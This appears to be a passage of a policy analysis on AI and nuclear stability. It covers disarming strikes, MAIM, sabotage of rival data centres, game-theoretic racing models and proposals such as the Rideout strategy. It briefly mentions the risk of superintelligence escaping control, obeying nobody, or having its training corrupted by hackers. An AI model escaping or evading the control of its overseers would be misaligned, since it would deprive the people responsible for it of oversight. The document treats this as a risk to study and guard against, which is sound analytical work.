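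Fearon also objects to arguments that grant AI any power that physics allows. Some limits hold for any intelligence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. A navy could choose patrol areas the same way. Governments could also isolate their command systems more strictly and use codes printed on paper. Fearon admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case.

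Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Fearon suggests that a worried state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as people smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits. His colleague Andrew Lim pointed out that missile submarines could operate in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no enemy submarine could follow them. Putting submarines in lakes is perhaps the safest of these options. Smuggled bombs would be useful for starting a war as well as for retaliating, and a government that found one in its own territory might well assume that an attack had begun. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

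Edward Geist, who worked on the 2018 RAND study, makes a more technical argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that a defender can make the task as hard as it likes by adding decoys and other deceptions. AI could help the defender design them.

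If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the reports to one another, far too many to check one by one. Good software can often find a plausible match without checking them all, so this number does not prove that the attacker will fail. Mathematical results about how hard a problem is in general may have little bearing on a case in which most of the objects are easy to tell apart. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard but would not go as far as Geist. The argument about deception is stronger, because a defender can deliberately create the cases that are hardest to sort out.

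Lalwani asked what a president would do if officials said that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that it had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. She and Winter-Levy also doubt that technical supremacy would bring complete political control, since the United States had that supremacy in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

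### If AI improves faster than the defences

Most of these replies assume the defender has time to respond. Some AI researchers expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy said the outcome would then depend on whether AI progress turned into military advantage faster than the threatened states could adapt.

The four routes would not all speed up equally. Fast research does not launch satellites or lay sensors on the seabed overnight.

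| Route | What could change within weeks | What the attacker still has to build | What the defender can do quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Analysis of existing sensor data | Satellites and underwater drones: 2–4 years | Send more submarines to sea and change their patrols |
| Mobile launchers | Analysis of existing satellite images | Satellites for continuous coverage | Disperse the launchers, then add nets and decoys within months |
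| Communications | Discovery of software flaws | Weapons to exploit the delay, many of which exist | Use spare channels and repair known flaws |
| Missile defence | Interceptor design and software | Interceptors in large numbers: 3–5 years | Add decoys and prepare other means of delivery |

Pimpale estimated these times for AI that speeds up research but is not superintelligent. Much more capable AI, or robots that could build factories, might shorten them.

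Building missile defences and tracking every submarine would therefore still be slow and visible even if research became very fast. The danger of sudden change is greater in communications and in the analysis of data that a country already collects. Rivals cannot respond to a breakthrough they do not know about, and Winter-Levy noted that they might not see the United States adopt better AI for processing intelligence.

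An attacker's secrecy can matter as much as its speed. Suppose an attacker needs two years to develop a way of finding launchers, and the defender needs three years to build a full countermeasure. If the defender discovers the project after one year, its launchers are vulnerable from year two to year four. If it discovers the project only when the system is finished, they are vulnerable until year five. A defender that began its precautions earlier, without waiting for proof, might never be vulnerable.

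A fast takeoff weakens Fearon's argument about testing less than it weakens the argument about countermeasures. An AI that improved a thousandfold in a month would still have no record of disarming strikes to learn from. The armed forces would still have to retrain their staff and rehearse the operation without alerting the enemy, and patrols would still be chosen at random. Faster progress might even make leaders less willing to trust a system, because they would have had less time to see it work. But this restraint depends on their judgement, and a leader who relied on AI for everything else might trust it too much. Lalwani accepted that a fast takeoff could change the calculation, and thought governments should prepare for it even if they considered it unlikely.

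### Less retaliation, or less confidence in it

AI could matter a great deal without making a disarming strike reliable. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If better tracking let the United States destroy 90 percent of them, about 60 would be left. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think such a reduction would change little, while American policy has long treated it as worthwhile. He regards this old dispute about damage limitation as political, since technical facts can't determine how much damage a government will accept.

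The answer also depends on when the government has to decide. Suppose the attack on eight submarines has a 66 percent chance of complete success, and the attacker has dealt with all the other weapons. Suppose also that the attacker loses nothing if the attack succeeds completely, 90 if one or more submarines survive, and 100 if it is struck first. The expected loss from attacking is then 0.34 × 90, or about 30, so the strike threshold is about 0.30.

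This strike would be absurd on an ordinary day, when leaders see perhaps a 1 percent chance of an enemy attack. In a crisis, if they thought an attack 40 percent likely, striking would look better than waiting. Leaders might reasonably require near-certainty before attacking out of the blue, but in a crisis they might attack with less. The example makes striking look better than it is, because it ignores the chance that missiles and bombers survive and treats a probability that no one can measure as known. But leaders under pressure might make the same mistakes.

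Fearon reaches a similar judgement without the numbers. He accepts that AI could reduce the retaliation an attacker should expect, but he still thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

A government's loss of confidence in its own systems is a separate danger, and Geist and Lohn's warning about tracking systems that do not work applies to cyberattacks too. A government might suspect that a rival's AI had entered its command network and be unable to rule it out. Fearon notes that such doubts could also discourage attacks, since a government that suspects its own systems is less sure that a complicated operation will work. That argument is strongest when both sides have the same doubts. If only the lagging state doubts its systems, it has more reason to send its launchers out early, let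 junior officers fire without orders from the capital, or launch on warning, despite the risk of a mistaken launch.

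## 2025–2026: whether a power behind in AI would strike first

If a nuclear power attacked a rival because it was behind in AI, the attacker would probably be China. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes the United States as the global leader in frontier models, the most capable AI systems. China's nuclear arsenal has grown much larger since 2020 but is still far smaller than that of the United States. Whether its leaders would consider an attack depends on how far behind they think they are, and on what they expect the United States to do with its lead.

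### What the two governments seem to believe

No measure of the gap in AI shows how much that gap would matter in a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same results and disagree about who was ahead. One might also have broken into the other's networks unnoticed, so that both entered a confrontation expecting to win.

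American leaders say that they are ahead and that staying ahead is vital. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and says that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chip exports, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would probably not let China buy these chips if it were convinced that the winner in AI would dominate the world.

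There is even less sign that Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that would let one state impose its will on the others despite their nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The American technology industry does much of the lobbying behind that story. But public statements are weak evidence about secret plans, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

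Beijing may also have reasons to be calm about losing the race. Mueller suggests that it might act as a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then putting the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory.

Whether Chinese leaders would strike first depends as much on what they expect AGI to do as on when they expect it to arrive. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI: attacks that other states cannot resist, defences that can stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda that can reshape a rival's politics. Only the first two would directly threaten China's ability to retaliate. A leader who expected only economic growth would have reason to fear that China's bargaining position would be weaker in ten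 years, but not that its missiles would stop working.

Forecasts of timing also differ. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks major economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. In the same collection, Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. A lagging state would have many years to protect itself on Mueller's timetable, but its leaders might have to decide quickly on Brundage's, with little idea of what they faced.

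Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because both sides would soon understand the risks. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. A shorter period of ambiguity also gives a state worried about its deterrent less time to disperse missiles and repair command systems, even if it gives suspicion less time to build up.

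RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that illustrates the ambiguity officials might face. In its Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players must recommend a response to the president knowing the project's budget and deadline, but not whether it will work or what China would do with the result.

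Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They think this disbelief may reduce the risk of preventive war but also make governments careless about losing control of the AI itself. Policymakers could change their minds quickly, however, if it became clear that one side's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

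### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's restatement of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, those powers will then use force to stop the rival, starting with cyberattacks on its data centres and going as far as missile or bomb attacks on its computers and power supplies.

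Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage or attack will change a rival government's plans for AI before anyone carries it out. For example, if an American company started training a system meant to design its own successors and Chinese spies found out, Chinese hackers could first corrupt the software so that training failed without an obvious cause. If the company continued, they could disable the data centre's electricity supply, and if it switched to generators, China could threaten to bomb the site. If the US government could foresee all this, it would have less reason to let the company begin, or more reason to offer China some assurance about the project.

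Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, in when a state would attack. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival obtains the dangerous system, because afterwards it may be too late. Its attack would therefore be preventive and would depend on a forecast of the rival's progress. It would also usually delay the rival, whereas nuclear retaliation would destroy it.

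Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, praised its candour but complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable. The complaint is reasonable, because the forecast and the recommendation need different evidence. The case that governments should accept a system of mutual sabotage depends on showing that it would be safer than the alternatives. To show that they are already in one, one would need evidence that they have threatened or planned sabotage and that their rivals take this seriously.

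#### The objections

Several critics replied within weeks or months. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined what the proposal would mean for US–China rivalry. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, was more sympathetic and tried to identify the changes MAIM would need to work as a deterrent.

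*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the three RAND analysts, objects that no clear threshold separates ordinary AI development from a bid for dominance. A government could forbid its rival to use AI to speed up AI research, for instance, but Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already have begun, since engineers now rely heavily on AI to write code. AI companies may therefore have crossed that line already, but a government that waits for an unmistakable leap in ability may act too late.

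There are also many targets. The RAND analyst puts them in the hundreds and doubts that intelligence about them would be reliable. To use invented numbers, if a country had 200 suitable data centres and could finish its project with any 40, an attacker would have to disable at least 161. The owner of a trained model can also copy its files to another site or country before an attack. Israel could set Iraq back by destroying one reactor at Osirak, but no single building is as important to American or Chinese AI.

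The most serious objection to the higher rungs of the ladder is the risk of escalation. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. A threat to bomb American or Chinese territory over a training run might therefore not be believable. Carrying it out could create pressure for preemption, as any raid on a nuclear power may.

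Sabotage on the lower rungs may have the opposite problem of being too easy. Mueller notes that defences discourage an attack only if attempting it has some downside for the attacker. If hacking a data centre takes little money or effort, a rival has little reason not to try, even when success is very unlikely. And if the victim cannot prove who was responsible, it cannot easily threaten to retaliate. Governments might therefore sabotage each other's AI projects constantly without deterring anyone from continuing them.

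#### What can be said in reply

The objection about thresholds is weaker than it may seem. The United States never announced exactly how much of Western Europe the Soviet army would have to overrun before the US would respond with nuclear weapons, and the uncertainty may have made Soviet leaders more careful. Rival governments could also make the threshold clearer through negotiation. But vagueness is more dangerous when a country's largest companies do the forbidden thing every day, because a government may cross the line without realising it.

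A supporter of MAIM can also accept that sabotage would only delay a project. If China is one year behind, delaying the American project by a year might be enough to prevent an American monopoly. This is probably the best answer to critics who point out that the targets are dispersed, but it works only if the attack does not lead the United States to redouble its efforts, move its computers underground and sabotage China in return.

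The escalation problem is harder to answer, because MAIM works only if the threatened bombing is frightening enough to deter and limited enough to carry out. The Cuban missile crisis offers MAIM's supporters some encouragement. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage, and think a government might do so again over AI. But even with photographs of the missiles, Kennedy chose a blockade over an air attack.

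### When a limited attack would pay

Suppose a government is considering bombing a rival's AI programme. The attack would succeed with probability q, and success would avert an expected loss of D. The attack would also have a probability e of starting a nuclear war, which would cause a loss of S. To expect a net benefit from attacking, the government would have to believe that q × D is greater than e × S.

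If q is 0.5, D is 20, e is 0.1 and S is 100, both sides of the comparison equal 10 and the attack just breaks even. D, like the expected loss from peace in the strike threshold, is already discounted for the chance that the danger never arrives. The table compares this case with others. All the numbers are invented, and S stays at 100.

| Attack | q | D | e | Gain (q × D) | Cost (e × S) | Does it pay? |
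|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Bombing data centres | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Breaks even |
| Bombing, but the rival soon rebuilds | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| Bombing, by leaders who are sure of disaster | 0.5 | 80 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| The same, against a rival likely to escalate | 0.5 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | No |

Sabotage easily passes the test, even if it has only a one-in-five chance of working. Bombing passes only if leaders expect a very large loss from waiting and a fairly small chance of escalation. Leaders who were sure that waiting would lead to disaster would accept any chance of nuclear war below 40 percent, so a mistaken belief about AGI could make an extremely reckless attack seem sensible to them.

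The calculation makes attacking look better than it is, because it leaves out everything the victim could do short of nuclear war. If conventional retaliation and lost trade would certainly add another 5 to the attacker's losses, the second attack in the table no longer breaks even. The calculation also assumes that leaders know e, although no one has ever bombed a nuclear power's main technology centres.

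#### Why a nuclear first strike looks worse still

A state that attacks its rival's territory with nuclear weapons has started a nuclear war, so it can no longer treat that war as a one-in-ten risk. In the earlier calculation of the strike threshold, a state that strikes a well-protected enemy loses F, which was 95. Even if the attack destroyed the whole AI programme (q = 1), the attacker would lose 95 to avoid a loss of 20.

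Nuclear weapons would also add little to an attack on data centres, which conventional bombs can destroy. They would be useful mainly in a disarming strike, an extremely difficult operation that requires finding hidden missiles and submarines. A state that is behind in AI is likely to be behind in the sensors and software needed to find them.

A limited nuclear first strike to stop a losing war is more plausible than a preventive or disarming one. Fearon argues that a state with AGI would gain only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could answer threats on important matters with "nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". If American drones guided by AI were destroying the Chinese navy in a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might fire one nuclear weapon at an American fleet to force a ceasefire.

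Fearon gives this as a reason for the leading state to be careful, and it is a good one. But his argument also implies that a nuclear power with much weaker conventional forces will rely more on nuclear threats. If the leading state presses its advantage anyway, its rival's lag makes nuclear use more likely, through a crisis or a conventional war.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

The RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash is the most direct study of the question. They use four variables to judge whether AGI could lead to preventive attack, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes the *Import AI* newsletter.

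1. The expected shift in the balance of power matters most if it is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up.
2. Preventive measures differ in how well they would work. A state has less reason to attack if the rival can continue with spare data centres.
3. They also differ in cost, which includes the risk of a general war.
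4. Leaders may or may not think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting.

These variables closely match the quantities in the calculation. The expected shift and the likelihood of conflict determine D, the effectiveness of the attack is q, and the losses from attacking include e × S.

Burdette and Demelash then apply the variables to three scenarios of preventive action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to lead to war than an attempt to prevent one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result for preventive attacks in general.

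Comparing the two governments' positions helps explain the finding. Before anyone has AGI, a lagging state that struck first would be attacking a nuclear power over a machine that might never work, or might give its owner much less than enthusiasts claim. Once one state has AGI, its leaders know what it can do. It may also give them better cyber weapons before their rival has similar help with defence. They can therefore be more confident about both q and D. The United States was in a roughly similar position in the late 1940s, when American officers and officials discussed preventive war and no Soviet ones are known to have done so.

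The rival would still have its nuclear weapons, which helps explain why the probability remains low. Burdette and Demelash reasoned about scenarios, so "low" is a judgement without a number. They examined the politics of AGI and assumed that rapid progress towards it would continue. Their finding about which side is more likely to attack fits the earlier record and needs no precise forecast, so it is probably more reliable than their estimate of how likely an attack is.

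The paper finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. Such leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack if they thought they could avoid a general war. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping them uninformed is hardly responsible.

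Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider preventive action much more likely than Burdette and Demelash of RAND do. Both can be right, because MAIM mostly predicts sabotage, and the table suggests that sabotage can be worthwhile when war is not. Their main disagreement is over whether a government would turn to bombing if its sabotage failed. Burdette and Demelash's caution seems better founded here, because no nuclear power is known to have bombed another's weapons laboratories to stop a new technology.

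### Sabotage and racing as a game

Game theorists have asked whether the United States and China could avoid such attacks if both would be better off without them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does.

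In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. If both do, each gets 5. A country therefore does better by choosing sabotage, whether its rival holds back (12 against 10) or sabotages it (5 against 2). Both choose sabotage and get 5 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players usually cooperate more when they can punish cheating in later rounds. One possible explanation is that a country might win a decisive advantage in one round, after which its rival may be unable to punish it.

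When Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as an AI that escapes control or helps terrorists, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage and racing adds a danger that harms both countries equally.

| Shared cost added by each saboteur | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival sabotages | Likely result |
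|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sabotage (12 against 10) | Sabotage (5 against 2) | Both sabotage |
| 2.5 | Hold back (10 against 9.5) | Sabotage (0 against −0.5) | Depends on trust |
| 4 | Hold back (10 against 8) | Hold back (−2 against −3) | Both hold back |

In the middle row, each country wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence resembles this situation. They say racing is self-defeating because the decisive advantage that countries hope to gain also makes the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would be that powerful, a rival has good reason to attack before another country gets it. Its owner may also fail to control it, or a government may use it against its own citizens.

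Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to keep a large enough lead to allow some delays for safety. They object that his plan seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed without unbearable harm to the United States. They think this is a lot to expect. The objection is strongest if Chinese leaders share Aschenbrenner's beliefs about superintelligence, and there is little evidence that they do.

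The models explain how two sensible governments could get stuck in a harmful race, but their results depend on payoffs that researchers choose. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) states that its model leaves out much of the complexity of the present race. It finds that countries will have reasons to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. In the table, that understanding would move both governments from the top row towards the bottom one. If only one government believed in the danger, it would hold back while the other kept accelerating.

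### What a lagging state can do instead

Instead of attacking or giving in, China can try to catch up by buying or making better chips, training more engineers and improving its algorithms. This leaves its other options available and does not directly threaten anyone's nuclear forces. The main danger is that both sides will neglect safety to save time. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who think losing is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI.

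Beijing may prefer stealing American AI research to attacking it, since theft is cheaper. Mueller expects a fast follower to make spying on this research a priority, and some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. A government that plans to copy its rival's research also has a reason not to bomb the laboratories producing it. If theft works well enough, it may therefore protect the leading state's programme from attack. Better security would then preserve the American lead but also remove one of China's reasons not to strike.

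Protecting its nuclear forces would help China more directly. More mobile missiles, quieter submarines and independent communications would keep F high for an American attacker even if China stayed behind in AI. These measures would guard against the loss of its nuclear deterrent, the one loss China could never reverse, though they would not win back lost markets or prevent cyber espionage. The work is slow and expensive but would cost much less than a war.

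Pressure on Taiwan is the most dangerous alternative. A blockade could cut off the island's chips and slow American AI without an attack on American soil. China would lose chips too, but it would lose less because it already has trouble buying the best ones. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Beijing's motives would be hard to read because it claimed the island long before AI mattered. American leaders might see a blockade as an attempt to win the AI race, and their response might look to Chinese leaders like an attempt to keep China down.

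A war that began over Taiwan could spread to AI even if neither side had planned a preventive attack. Mueller notes that either side might then bomb or hack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Once the two countries were fighting, the main danger would be preemption, and both would have less time and worse information than in a peacetime rivalry.

### Proposals to lower the risk

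*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first. The name comes from Cold War language, in which a second-strike force is one that can ride out an attack. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

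In the calculation above, sturdier data centres reduce q, so a rival gains less by attacking them. Countermeasures reduce D, so the United States has less to fear if China gets ahead and less reason to attack Chinese laboratories. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller writes elsewhere that such defences have drawbacks, because a country has to pay for most of them in advance, strict security slows down research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Governments that think a few months' delay could lose them the race will find these drawbacks hardest to accept.

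Rideout also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need AI projects to be easy to sabotage so that rivals can restrain each other, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to make sabotage difficult. If deterrence by sabotage works, hardening the data centres would weaken it, and might leave a frightened rival with no option except accepting defeat or bombing something. If it does not work, easy targets make attacks more likely. The evidence favours Rideout, since its benefits do not depend on rivals agreeing about a red line. But its supporters should take seriously the risk that a frightened rival would attack, because data centres that China cannot reach will reassure it only if it also believes that its missiles are safe.

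Other proposals therefore focus on how the leading state intends to use its lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Mueller's options include offering a rival more openness or a share of the technology, to make peace more attractive than an attack. The United States could promise, for example, never to use AI to overthrow another nuclear power's government or disable its deterrent. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would expect to lose much less by being behind.

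Whether a rival would believe a promise of restraint is the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses for thirty years, but the United States then left it with only six months' notice, which would not reassure a rival that needed years to build new submarines.

Restraint is more believable when other countries can see it and when reversing it takes a long time. The United States could not secretly launch 100,000 missile interceptors or fill the Pacific with underwater drones, so if it decided not to build them and later reversed that decision, China would have years of warning. A promise not to use AI to search for flaws in Chinese command networks is much less believable, because no other country could check it. American restraint could therefore reduce China's fears about missile defences and submarines but do little about its fear of a sudden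 cyberattack.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest a partial remedy. They think traditional arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are too alike and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, perhaps with separate hardware or watermarks. A rival would then have less reason to treat every large data centre as a weapon. Companies might join to win government contracts, but states with more to hide would have less reason to label their systems honestly.

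Rendall and colleagues also raise the more speculative possibility that AGI itself could help countries make binding commitments, which would weaken declining states' main reason for preventive war. Until then, they think joint research on AI safety has better prospects than a ban or an international monopoly. Governments might refuse the monitoring that a ban requires, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers. Shared safety research would help whoever builds superintelligence first keep control of it.

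Joint safety research would reduce the danger of an AI that obeys nobody, but would do much less to reassure a government that fears its rival. Beijing might find a superintelligence that reliably follows American orders more frightening than one that malfunctions. Unless safety research came with restraint that China can verify, success in controlling AI could increase the fear of being behind.
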